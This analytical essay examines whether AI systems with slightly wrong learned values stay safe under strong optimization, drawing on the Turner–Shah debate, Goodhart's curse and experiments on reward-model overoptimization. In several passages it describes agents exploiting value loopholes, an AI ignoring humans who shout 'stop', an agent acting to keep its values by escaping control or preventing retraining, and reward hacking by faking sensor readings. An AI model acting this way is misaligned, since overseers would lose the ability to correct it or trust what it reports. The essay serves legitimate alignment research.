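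A commenter was more worried about mistakes that follow a pattern, such as sometimes showing the agent cubic zirconia, which looks like diamond. Among 1,000 rewards, ten random mistakes might strengthen ten unrelated habits once each, whereas ten rewards for cubic zirconia strengthen the same habit ten times.

The commenter added that the outcome depends on how many similar concepts the agent could learn. If there are few, roughly correct training may be enough for the agent to learn the right one, but if there are many, it may learn a similar concept instead, and further training won't necessarily move it towards the one people had in mind.

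Even 1,000 correct rewards can fail to determine what the agent values. If every clear stone in training is a diamond, an agent that values clear stones earns exactly the same rewards as one that values diamonds. The developers could add some quartz and give no reward for it, but only if they thought of quartz. Another critic of Turner's proposal expects the agent to learn to value a jumble of things that went along with diamonds in training. The universe that best satisfies those values probably contains something other than diamonds.

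Turner is right that judging 1,000 real events is a far smaller task than judging every possible plan. But judging only those events also provides less information about what the agent will do when its options look nothing like them.

### Byrnes's conflict off-stage

Steven Byrnes thinks Turner's design seems free of conflict only because the description leaves out the programmer. A programmer who wants diamonds has his own concept of a diamond. An agent with a grader pursues whatever fits the grader's concept, while an agent with learned values pursues whatever fits its own. Either concept can differ from the programmer's.

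When an agent exploits the difference between the values it learned and the values its programmer intended, the programmer sees a loophole where the agent sees a brilliant new way to make diamonds. Byrnes concludes that the conflict is still there but has moved out of view.

This limits what reflection can do. A reflective agent avoids ideas that it expects to mislead it, but it judges what is misleading by its own values. If it values clear stones, a plan to make quartz isn't misleading by that standard, so the agent has no reason to avoid it.

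Shah gives a case in which an agent isn't sure what its own value requires. The agent is an AI system that values diamonds and runs fleets of factories, so even a 0.001% gain in efficiency is worth a lot to it. It thinks of a process that uses less energy but leaves some impurities in the stones. Because a mistake would be serious, it thinks hard about how impure a stone can be before it stops being a diamond.

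Shah says we could describe this as a search for errors in the agent's concept of a diamond, which the agent then has to defend against. He asks how that differs from a proposer searching for errors in a grader.

Turner answers that the agent may stumble on such errors but wants to avoid them, whereas a grader-optimizer looks for them. Charles Foster, defending Turner's position, added that the agent's desire to make diamonds also guides how it thinks about its own concept of a diamond. It might look for savings that don't affect purity. Or it might accept stones that are 99.9% pure, but only after finding a way to commit itself never to lower the limit again.

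That commitment could matter a great deal. Suppose each improvement lowers purity by a tenth of a percentage point, and an agent compares new stones only with its most recent ones. After 500 improvements, half of every stone would be impurities, a decline that Foster's agent foresees and prevents.

But the agent's foresight doesn't make its limit on impurity match the one its makers would choose. Foster guessed, with low confidence, that an agent without special training about purity would tolerate roughly as much impurity as it found acceptable when it first formed the concept. If its makers need much purer stones, the agent will defend its own limit as carefully as it would have defended theirs.

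Foster also denied that such an agent is drawn to the differences between its values and human values. Foster said the agent would not prefer plans that people would hate over plans they would like if both satisfied its values equally well, and that it has a reason to stop its values from drifting further. Shah rewrote Foster's paragraph to be about an agent and its evaluator, and asked which part had become false.

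Foster had also argued that a grader-optimizer has an incentive to manipulate its grader even when everything has gone according to plan, meaning that the developers have given the agent the motivation they intended. Shah took the phrase to mean that the whole design had worked, and answered that the grader would then be perfect and the agent couldn't manipulate it.

Shah then challenged Foster to describe a failure of a grader-optimizer that has no counterpart for an agent with learned values. The story had to end in a bad outcome and couldn't rely on what the agent was "trying" to do. In Shah's example of a failure with a counterpart, a grader-optimizer alters its own brain so that it seems to have plenty of diamonds. An agent with learned values could do something similar if it kept seeing diamonds when it received rewards, came to value the sight of them, and later altered its brain to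 see them everywhere. Foster responded with a longer account of how he pictured the two designs, but didn't offer a story.

### How an agent thinks, and how it came to think that way

Foster's main reply to the selection argument separates the question of how an agent should think, such as whether it should aim at a grade or at diamonds, from the question of how developers can produce an agent that thinks that way. Turner's essays address the first question, and he says explicitly that they leave training aside. The pictures of diamonds are a failure of training, so they fall under the second question.

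Training can fail under any design. Developers who want a grader-optimizer might train the wrong grader, or a proposer that pursues something other than high grades. Foster therefore counts two problems for grader designs (failed training and an incentive to fool the grader) and one for learned values (failed training).

Besides rejecting the count, Shah thinks that both problems come from a deeper one, which is that people find it hard to evaluate an AI system's plans accurately. He argues roughly as follows:

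- To teach the right values, developers need to evaluate plans accurately. Otherwise they will reward the wrong ones, as they did with the pictures.
- If they can evaluate plans accurately, they already have a grader that the agent can't fool.
- So developers who can teach the right values can also build a safe grader.

Shah himself calls this argument very loose and notes that teaching values may require only an 80% solution to the problem of evaluation, while a safe grader may require a solution of more than 99%. Turner's point about the number of judgments suggests that this difference is large. Developers might judge a thousand training events well and still be unable to judge a plan that a superintelligence had designed to fool them.

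Foster thought the deeper problem was understanding an AI system's internal reasons. If developers could read those reasons, they could reward thoughts about diamonds and discourage thoughts about pictures, even when the plans were too complicated to check. Shah accepted this as a way of evaluating plans accurately.

But Foster didn't see why anyone with that ability would build an agent that wants grades. The developers would have to keep watching it for attempts to fool the grader, and the agent would have no desire to preserve this safeguard. The developers could instead use the same ability to make the agent want what they want.

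Shah answered that people often don't know what they want an AI system to value. If they can't decide between diamonds and sapphires, a grader can give the highest rating to a plan that helps them decide. An agent that already values diamonds has no such reason to wait for them to decide. Foster eventually agreed that learned values weren't obviously the better design, though they still seemed more promising to him.

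They also disagreed about how the argument should affect research. Whichever side was right, Shah expected most AI systems in the near and medium term to have direct goals, such as making diamonds. He would still work on tools that help people check what an AI system is doing, because those tools could reveal a shard that is subtly wrong. Turner said it would be stunning if research priorities stayed the same after such a large change of view, and he feared that people would waste time trying to build graders that can't be exploited.

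### Mocha and latte

Turner also disputes the claim that an agent with slightly wrong values is searching for errors. Someone had argued to him that such an agent makes no error from its own point of view, but that from a human point of view it searches for plans that its shards rate more highly than people would. Turner replied by asking whether, if his child likes mocha and he likes latte, the child is searching for drinks that the child rates more highly than he does.

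The child is just looking for a mocha. Turner adds that even if the description were right, this wouldn't be an optimizer's curse.

He accepts that some differences in values are deadly. If an AI system values paperclips and people value love, the system's plans will be systematically bad for people. But he explains the harm differently. Power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so the system would take them from people, leaving little love in the world.

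The coffee example supports Turner as long as each person buys their own drink. If the café adds a thousand drinks to its menu, the child may find a better mocha, but the parent can still have a latte. Paperclips are different because making them uses up resources that people need.

The example also leaves out delegation. Suppose the parent sends the child to choose a drink for both of them, and the child chooses by taste. The child's taste now stands in for the parent's, and with a longer menu the child may well choose a drink the parent can't stand. Developers who build an agent to make diamonds are in a similar position, because they rely on the agent's values in place of their own.

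### U, T and V

The Arbital article on Goodhart's curse makes a distinction that helps to separate these claims. As before, V is what people truly value. T is the target that the makers formally give the AI system, in the hope that it means V, and U is the system's current estimate of T. An agent with learned values has no formal target, so T can stand for what it would pursue if it made no mistakes by its own standards. (If its shards don't add up to a single standard, this is a simplification.)

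The total overestimate then has two parts:

U − V = (U − T) + (T − V)

Suppose the makers want diamonds, but training has produced an agent that values clear stones of any kind. V is then the number of tonnes of diamond that a plan produces, and T is the number of tonnes of clear stone. The agent is choosing between three plans:

| Plan | U at first | U after learning | T | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
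| Press carbon into diamonds | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Grow clear quartz | 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Try an unproven crystal process | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At first, the agent chooses the unproven process, which produces only sludge. U was 5,000 too high compared with T. The result disappoints the agent as well as its makers, so the agent improves its predictions. A reflective agent might have distrusted such an extreme estimate and avoided the process from the start.

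The agent also learns how much quartz it can grow, and chooses to grow it next. It gets the 1,000 tonnes of clear stone it expected, so U equals T, but its makers get no diamonds. The agent could think about the quartz plan for a century without finding anything wrong with it. If it had corrected its estimate of the unproven process but never learned about quartz, it would have made 10 tonnes of diamond.

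Turner's case for reflection is therefore strong where U exceeds T, because acting on those errors gets the agent less of what it wants. But reflection gives the agent no reason to change where T exceeds V. Shah expects that a careful, reflective agent with enough power will bring about roughly what it would want after thinking things through. Whether people would want the same outcome depends, he says, on how they built the agent.

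### Is the gap between T and V a curse?

Wrongly learned values bring the problem back by Yudkowsky's standard but not by Turner's. For Turner, the agent hasn't overestimated anything, judged by its own values. For Yudkowsky, Goodhart's curse concerns the difference between a proxy and V, and T is a proxy. The Arbital article says that the curse still applies wherever T exceeds V, and adds in a note that we would call these places errors afterwards, if we survived.

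Whatever we call the gap, it can grow with search in much the same way as the optimizer's curse. Suppose V, the difference between T and V, and the agent's estimation error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent takes the option with the highest U:

| Number of options | Average T − V of the choice, with estimation error | Average T − V of the choice, with perfect estimates |
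|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

Perfect estimates make the gap larger, because the agent then selects only for T rather than partly for its own estimation errors. But in this model the average V of the choice always equals the average gap, so people also benefit from more search and better estimates.

They may not gain if the differences between T and V are heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that optimizing a measure can work against the goal in this case. Quartz creates this kind of extreme difference, because the agent can produce far more of it than of anything its makers want.

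We can't tell from the size of the gap whether people will lose by it. As in the nail factory, someone with the opposite values (twice T minus V) would gain, and would value the quartz plan at 2,000. *The reverse Goodhart problem* adds that these values are as complicated as V and have the same proxy, so neither complexity nor the use of a proxy explains why we expect a loss. The explanation must be something we know about human values in particular. It is easy to give in the diamond case, because the makers know they have no use for quartz.

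Knowledge can remove the agent's estimation errors, but it doesn't by itself bring T closer to V. It can even remove a safeguard. In Yudkowsky's example, T is a definition of human values that people give an AI system by referring to human brains in some particular way. Early on, the system knows that it understands brains poorly, so it learns about T from what people do and say. If they warn it that killing the housecat is bad, it treats the warning as evidence about T.

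Later it scans a brain in detail and works out exactly what T requires, which is giving people heroin. By then it has nothing more to learn about T from people, so it ignores them when they shout "stop!" T was wrong from the beginning, but the system's uncertainty about T had kept it from causing the worst consequences.

One remedy is to keep the system uncertain about T, but Yudkowsky objects that if nothing can reduce that uncertainty, human protests can't teach the system anything. Its programmers could instead have it avoid anything that might be bad according to some plausible view of human values. But if it were cautious enough to avoid every real difference between T and V, it might never act. The programmers might then switch off the caution in cases that looked safe, and a wide search would find the cases they had misjudged.

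People also can't count on the agent's help. An agent that values clear stones is no worse off, by its own values, when its makers get no diamonds. Foster pointed out that an agent with slightly wrong values would want to keep those values, which could lead it to escape its makers' control or prevent further training.

The makers could try to give the agent a value that refers to them, such as making whatever stones its makers would want on reflection. Making quartz would then be a mistake by the agent's own standard, and the agent would have a reason to find out what its makers want. This turns some differences between T and V into differences between U and T, which the agent is willing to correct. But Yudkowsky warns that people can also make errors in defining how the agent should learn from them, and the agent would have no reason to correct those errors.

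## Do people show that imperfect values can survive strong optimization?

People provide some evidence that imperfect values can survive strong optimization, but nobody has observed a person with anything like the power the argument is about. Someone who loves a relative usually wants that relative to get what he or she wants. This value refers to another mind, much like the value of making whatever stones one's makers would want. In an August 2022 dialogue with an imagined Yudkowsky, Turner offered his own brother as a counterexample.

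### Turner's brother

Turner's brother cares about him in an ordinary, imperfect way. Turner thinks that if his brother became a superintelligent dictator, the future would still contain a lot that Turner values, although it might be bad for other reasons. He believes the argument that strong optimization destroys imperfect values is wrong, because otherwise either his brother's caring would have to be perfect or that future would have to be worthless by Turner's true values.

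Turner makes the same argument about himself. The curse seems to imply that if he lived for a very long time and became very clever, his brother would deeply regret the result, but Turner doesn't believe that. He later published the dialogue with a warning that he now considers the presentation "somewhat confused", and he doesn't claim that the real Yudkowsky would endorse the lines Turner wrote for him.

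The dialogue introduces the curse with a raffle. The winner can choose either a book worth 10 or one of many widgets worth 1 each. The winner's rating of the book has a standard deviation of 1, and the ratings of the widgets have a standard deviation of 4. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, and the winner takes the highest-rated prize, the results are as follows:

| Number of widgets | Chance of choosing a widget | Average value of the choice | Average value of a random pick |
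|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| 55 | 50% | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| 500 | 97% | 1.2 | 1.0 |

With about 55 widgets, the winner has an even chance of going wrong. But choosing by rating still works better than choosing at random, even with 500 widgets. The raffle shows how a wide search can miss a good option, but none of its options is disastrous, since the worst possible result is a widget.

Turner accepts that the same thing would happen to him if he rated an enormous number of plans for improving himself and took the highest-rated one. But he says he wouldn't use this procedure, because he already knows it's foolish.

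### Is the caring perfect, or the future worthless?

The imagined Yudkowsky isn't surprised that brothers care about each other. He says evolution favoured people who helped their kin, and over many generations it built elaborate machinery that only feels simple from the inside. Turner replies that this explains how the machinery got there but not why it works, much as "I just took it to the shop" explains little about why a car is so fast. He adds that evolution failed to make people value spreading their genes, yet the care for kin it did produce still works in a modern world very unlike the one where it evolved.

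The brother's caring still contains errors after long selection, so that selection is no defense of the claim that every error is fatal. It does make it less likely that developers could easily produce the same kind of caring in an AI system. Both sides of the dialogue admit that they don't know how the mechanism works, so Turner's example doesn't show developers how to reproduce it.

In a later discussion of whether people could trust one another with such power, a commenter suggested that the main hope is for one person's values to refer to another's. If the brother wants Turner to have whatever Turner wants, their tastes can differ without harm. The commenter wasn't sure this reference would survive the brother's reflection on his values, but thought it might in the right person. If this is what protects Turner, we can learn little from his example about an agent that simply values clear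 stones.

Others are more willing to accept that the dictator's future might be worthless. Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk, points out that the usual argument also applies to humans. If a slight difference in values is fatal under extreme optimization, people should fear each other's values too, and perhaps even the slightly different values they themselves would have after reading a book.

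Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander's comparison with trains around San Francisco. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it doesn't matter which line a passenger takes, but beyond West Oakland one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, someone who wants as much happiness as possible and someone who only wants to prevent suffering agree about most everyday cases, but with unlimited power the first might fill the universe with bliss and the second might empty it. Carlsmith expects that many people would do far better than a system that fills the universe with paperclips. One of his readers disagreed, and said that a share of the future run according to an average person's considered wishes would have roughly zero value.

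How the brother trades off his own projects against Turner's could matter more than whether he cares about Turner perfectly. Suppose he divides all available resources, keeping a share x and giving Turner a share y, and maximizes ln(x) + 0.01·ln(y). He cares only a hundredth as much about Turner's share as about his own, but he still gives Turner about 1% of everything, because each extra unit is worth less to him the more he already has. That would make Turner very rich. If he instead maximized x + 0.01·y, with the same small weight on Turner's share, he would give Turner nothing and leave him destitute.

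### Too little search, and too little foresight

The imagined Yudkowsky also suggests that people avoid the worst of the curse because they are mild optimizers, who don't search hard enough to find the very bad options. Turner complains that he can't tell what "powerful enough search" means or why he should expect anyone to do it. His complaint is reasonable, since the suggestion seems to explain away counterexamples to the theory. But every brother so far has had ordinary human abilities, so their good behaviour is poor evidence about much stronger selection.

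Turner's evidence about stronger selection comes from introspection. He imagines being offered an improvement that would lead him to harm his brother, and notices he would refuse. He limits his claim to harm he could foresee, and he concedes in a footnote that people may find it hard to increase their intelligence without changing their values.

Turner would need very good foresight to get through a long series of improvements safely. If he had a 99.9% chance of judging each one correctly, his chance of judging 1,000 of them correctly would be about 37%, though he might be able to repair some mistakes later.

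One critic objected that Turner's values come from a familiar range of situations, and that a much smarter Turner would leave that range. His behavior would then depend mainly on how his mind happened to generalize, which he can't easily observe in advance. Another commenter, replying to Carlsmith, wouldn't trust even their present self with unlimited power, because power corrupts people.

History doesn't offer a clean test. In a separate online exchange, someone who thought superintelligent versions of their friends would be broadly fine asked for examples of well-intentioned dictators who had made things worse, but expected to object that any such dictator either didn't mean well or lacked the power to impose decisions.

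### Ideas that people invent for themselves

Wei Dai thinks people are evidence against the idea that imperfect values can survive strong optimization. People have the kind of learned values Turner describes, yet they join cults, fall for scams and adopt disastrous ideologies. Turner replied that most of these cases involve adversaries who shape ideas to win over their victims. Dai agreed that this happens and suggested Scientology as a possible example, but he thinks many bad religions and philosophies come from people who were honestly trying to answer hard questions for themselves.

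Turner said this made him think dangerous ideas were more common than he had assumed, and he asked for something to read. Dai mentioned Heaven's Gate, a religious group, and a book on popular delusions that he hadn't read. Neither had figures for how often such ideas occur or how many start without an adversary.

Dai worries more about scale, because an AI system as capable as a whole society might have to search through as many ideas as the society does. Suppose one idea in 100 million is both dangerous and convincing. Someone who seriously considers 10,000 ideas in a lifetime has about a 0.01% chance of encountering one, which fits Turner's sense that the curse hardly affects him. A society of 10 million such people would encounter about 1,000, and so would an AI system that did all their thinking. Most people in the society would not share any given delusion and might be able to contain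 it, but a single AI system might have no one to contradict it. Dai adds that dangerous ideas may be even more common in unfamiliar territory, where an AI system would look for plans better than any human's.

Turner had also said that competition between ideas presumably shaped the major religions, without anyone choosing to deceive. That weakens his reply about adversaries, because ideas could compete in the same way inside an AI system or among many copies of one.

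Turner considers the issue secondary to his case against agents that aim at a grade. He expects a smart agent with learned values to want to avoid dangerous ideas, but Dai doubts that wanting to avoid them is enough. Dai would rather find out what correct reasoning is, so that people and AI systems could safely consider any idea or at least know which ones are dangerous.

### How different is too different?

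Turner recommends a related argument by Katja Grace about how accurate an AI system's values need to be. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that human values cover a range. People would probably still differ after thinking as carefully as they could, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the thinking went. If an AI system's values fell within this range, the future it chose would be no worse on average than one chosen by another human. The argument for disaster therefore depends on how close to human values an AI system's values must be, and Grace says nobody knows.

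Grace also finds it hard to describe a slight error in an AI system's values that would be catastrophic. The system might, for example, have a slightly different concept of justice, or value satisfaction a little too much compared with joy. In Yudkowsky's examples of fragile values, a value is missing altogether. Without boredom, for instance, the best future might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace compares this to drawing a face without a nose. A child drawing from memory might do that, but AI systems trained on photographs of faces almost never do.

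A published reply to Grace agrees that some small errors are harmless. Suppose U never differs from V by more than ε for any option. Let a be the option with the highest U and b the option with the highest V. Then:

V(a) ≥ U(a) − ε ≥ U(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε

If U is always within ε of people's values, the option with the highest U is at most 2ε worse for people than the best option, however wide the search. For example, if values run from 0 to 100 and U is always within 1 point, people lose at most 2 points.

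The reply is about a different kind of error, in which U is nearly perfect in ordinary cases but completely wrong in a few others. If U is wrong by 100 points about one option in a million and right about the rest, its average error is only 0.0001 points, but argmax could still choose the one option that is worthless. The reply's example is an AI system that hacks every sensor so that things look fine when they aren't. People would reward this because they couldn't tell the difference. Nearly everyone would hate it if they knew, despite their different values, so people's ability to live with each other's values doesn't show that they could live with this error.

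The example of AI-generated faces doesn't settle the question either, because a system that generates faces imitates existing examples. According to the reply, if the system instead searched for whatever a face detector rated most highly, the result wouldn't be a face. Grace's comparison is more reassuring about systems that imitate people than about systems that have to find plans much better than any human has made.

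Grace does not expect every useful system to search like that. A house-tidying robot could run on a huge number of simple rules, with no tendency to look for strange new ways to tidy. According to the reply, this could be true for easy tasks, but if humanity can't currently do something, a system that reliably does it must have found a new way, whether or not it maximizes anything.

### When is imperfect alignment good enough?

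We can also judge imperfect values by comparing the results of delegating to an agent who has them with the results of choosing for ourselves. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a person, Alice, who can choose for herself or let an agent, Bob, choose for her. Bob may have better information or more options, but his values may differ from hers.

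They prove that Alice should be willing to delegate every possible decision to Bob only if, whenever she would prefer one act to another after learning his beliefs and values, he would too. Bob must always do at least as well as Alice would, so even a tiny disagreement can make him fail the test in some decision. Turner's brother could fail it too, since a dictator makes every decision. But Turner claims only that his brother would make a good future for him, which could be true even if the brother chose a little worse than Turner would in many cases.

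Delegating a particular decision requires much less. In one example, a box is equally likely to contain −$400, $25, $100 or $225. Alice would lose $12.50 on average by opening it, so on her own she would leave it shut. Bob can rule out one of the wrong amounts before he decides, but he judges money by its square root, so a loss of $400 counts as −20 and a gain of $100 as 10. If he leaves the box shut when he's indifferent, he earns Alice about $23 on average. He would earn her about $29 if he shared her values, but she still does better by letting him decide than by deciding herself.

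Herrmann and colleagues add a $50 fee, which they subtract from the amount in the box, and conclude that Alice should still delegate. But if she paid the fee only when Bob opened the box, she would lose about $2 on average. Their score doesn't reflect this loss because they also subtract the fee from the boxes Bob leaves shut, which makes leaving them shut look better. The fee lowers his score by $50 in each of the six cases (out of 12) where he opens the box and raises it by $50 in each of the other six, so his overall score is the same whatever the fee. Their conclusion would hold if the fee were below about $46.

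Better information doesn't always make up for different values. Another box is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, so opening it is worth 2 on average. Bob again rules out one wrong amount, but half the time he values opening the box at 4 more than Alice does, and half the time at 3 less. She would get about 2.33 from a Bob with her values but only 1.92 from this one, so she should decide for herself. (The paper makes the gap look larger because its total omits two of Bob's good choices.)

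Bob's range of options, which the paper calls his reach, can matter more than either. If his worst option is better for Alice than her best, she gains by delegating even if he tries to choose the worst option for her. But his reach can also include options much worse for her than any of her own.

The paper assumes that Alice and Bob maximize expected utility, so it doesn't test whether an agent with learned habits would behave differently. It also suggests that people could learn whom to trust by trying each arrangement repeatedly, and reports preliminary simulations in which this works. The authors recommend this method only when the stakes are low, so they would not use it to decide whether to give a superintelligent brother control of the future.

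## What happens in experiments without argmax or without a separate evaluator?

In many experiments without argmax or without a separate evaluator, true quality rises and then falls as optimization continues. In others, it declines little or not at all. Most of the experiments use language models that write single answers, so they are better evidence about selection than about agents that make plans.

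### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared two ways of selecting answers. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences between pairs of answers. Then they optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

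One method was best-of-n sampling, which takes the argmax over n answers from the language model. The other was reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model in small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely. The trained model then writes one answer without comparing it with others.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, which measures how far the optimized choices have moved from the original ones. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas describe the gain in gold score well:

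- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy, and a larger β makes the gain wear off sooner. The researchers chose the first formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. (The second formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.)

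Under both formulas, the gold score rises and then falls. Under the first, it peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at four times the KL divergence of the peak. Under the second, it returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Losing the whole gain can take an enormous search with best-of-n, because the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If the gold score peaked at 100 answers, it would take about 5 million to lose the whole gain.

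Leaving out argmax therefore didn't prevent the decline. With reinforcement learning, the answers improved and then worsened at much higher KL divergence than with best-of-n. But Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the methods, because a model can change in ways that affect neither score. At equal proxy scores, the results looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

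They also tried penalizing KL divergence during reinforcement learning. The penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they suspect this result depends on the training settings.

The gold score's decline rules out the mildest explanation, noise like that in Garrabrant's correlated-normal example, because such noise would have let the score keep rising. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise was of a different kind or other types of Goodhart failure were involved.

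A gold model can differ from human judgment, and this kind of experiment can't detect a mistake that the gold model shares with its proxies. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) points out a related problem in image generators, where a measure can be accurate for single images and still be wrong about the image a search selects. The study therefore included hand checks of both selected and random images.

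### Choosing by lottery

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested argmax more directly by selecting from the same answers with both best-of-n and a random draw weighted by the Boltzmann formula. They collected 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts and used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard.

They repeated this with proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached. The peak gain rose roughly linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxies, this line explained 99.2% of the variation under best-of-n and 99.1% under the lottery, though a line in log M fitted almost as well. More data improved the peak in much the same way whether or not the rule was argmax.

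Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the gain in a simplified model with normally distributed gold scores:

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the limit set by the data by 37%, from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further optimization can't raise this limit and risks overoptimizing the proxy.

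A lottery can avoid the decline if its optimizing power, k, is set well. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and then runs a Boltzmann lottery among them. They trained small proxies on a gold model's preferences, sometimes with 25% of the labels wrong, and used them to score 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When best-of-n overoptimized, a well-chosen k let the lottery reach the peak without the decline. When a proxy was misleading from the start, the best choice was k = 0, which ignores the proxy.

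Choosing k in this way requires some true scores. Khalaf and colleagues show that the lottery's average true value stops rising with k once U and V are no longer correlated among the answers it tends to pick. In the railway junction described earlier, U and V are already slightly negatively correlated when all four settings are equally likely (covariance −0.01), so even the gentlest lottery lowers the average true value.

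Khalaf and colleagues describe four possible results as selection gets stronger: true quality may keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state that it can turn at most once, whatever the true values are, but this is too strong. Suppose the top 10% of answers by score are good, except that the top 0.1% are bad, except that the top one in a million are good again. All other answers are bad. Best-of-n then gives these results:

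| Number of answers (n) | Chance that the selected answer is good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.9% |

The example is artificial, but it shows that the claim needs a further assumption about how true quality varies with the score. Without one, true quality could fall after one peak and then rise to another as the search continues.

### Keeping argmax and changing the score

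The decline can also shrink while argmax stays in place. *From Curiosity to Caution* tests best-of-n on questions with known answers, so it doesn't need a gold model. A language model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers per question. The researchers compared an ordinary reward model with a "caution" score, a form of pessimism that penalizes answers unlike the model's typical ones, and with a combination of the two. In each cell, the first number is the highest percentage of correct answers at any n, and the second is the percentage at n = 512:

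| Test | Reward model | Caution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BBH-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

All three methods pick the highest-scoring answer, so argmax alone can't explain the drop from 17.3% to 1.7%. The reward model must have given some of its highest scores to unusual wrong answers. On BBH-Hard, using the caution score alone worked better than combining it with the reward model's score, even though the researchers had trained the caution score only on school mathematics.

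Other work changes both the score and the selection rule. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n overoptimizes when n is large. They propose a pessimistic method that accepts or rejects answers partly at random, and prove that its performance doesn't get worse as n grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* describes that method as too conservative in practice, because it also avoids some better but unusual answers.

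Argmax has an advantage when the evaluator is good enough. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), no reward model works better for best-of-n than one that ranks every answer correctly, but in reinforcement learning such a model can do worse than a less accurate one. So when a system trained by reinforcement learning performs poorly, errors in its reward model aren't the only possible cause.

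### Training without a reward model

Some training methods have no separate reward model at all. The best known is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains a language model on pairs of answers where people have marked the one they prefer. It works as follows:

1. Start from the usual goal of reinforcement learning, which is a high reward minus a penalty of strength b on KL divergence.
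2. The best possible solution gives each answer a new probability proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/b). This is the Boltzmann formula with k = 1/b.
3. Rearrange the formula to get reward = b·log(new probability / old probability) + C, where C is the same for every answer to a given prompt.
4. When comparing two answers to the same prompt, C cancels out. The language model's own probabilities therefore imply how strongly people should prefer one answer to the other.
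5. Adjust the language model until these implied preferences match the real ones as closely as possible.

The reward is therefore implicit in the policy. Suppose b is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of answer A and halves the probability of answer B. The implicit reward of A is then 0.14 higher than that of B, which implies that people prefer A about 53% of the time. To imply 90%, training would have to multiply the ratio of A's probability to B's by about 3.5 billion. Such large changes are possible because any particular long answer starts out extremely improbable.

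Selection happens here during training, which searches for network weights that fit the preferences. The trained model then writes its answer word by word, without rating alternatives or optimizing the implicit reward.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, still found overoptimization. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven penalty strengths for each. They measured how often GPT-4 judged the trained model's summary better than the one in the dataset.

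With all three methods, summaries improved and then got worse as KL divergence grew. When the penalty was weak, the best results often came after only a quarter of the training data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, and their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well.

DPO tends to produce longer and longer answers because people often preferred longer ones in the training data. Rafailov and colleagues corrected for length, but the summaries still got worse after a point.

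### Is it overoptimization or overfitting?

Rafailov and colleagues suggest that the cause may differ from the one in reinforcement learning, where the model keeps generating new answers and the reward model may overrate some of them. DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, and its objective barely constrains the probabilities the model assigns to other answers.

They illustrate this with three possible answers to one prompt. One person prefers the first to the second, another has the opposite preference, and nobody has rated the third. Suppose all three start out equally likely. A model that gives the first two 50% each meets the training objective, but so does one that gives both close to zero and the third nearly all the probability. In a small artificial environment, Rafailov and colleagues saw a similar shift in probability from sequences in the data to sequences outside it.

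*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) treats DPO's trouble as a different problem, overfitting, where the model fits its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. DPO doesn't use a reward model to score answers that the model being trained has found, so no reward model can score them too highly.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the opposite view. It describes both reinforcement learning and DPO as maximizing an estimated reward as if it were perfect, though DPO does so indirectly. The paper proposes adding pessimism to DPO, much as others have done for best-of-n.

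I think the objection is partly right. The implicit reward comes from the trained model's own probabilities, so any answer that training made more likely has a high implicit reward by definition. The implicit reward therefore can't explain why the model came to favour that answer. Neth raised this difficulty about inferring U from a system's behaviour. We could instead use the training goal as the proxy, since the developers choose it in advance. Optimizing that goal too far did make the summaries worse. That is enough to count as overoptimization, even if the three-answer example works differently from the optimizer's curse.

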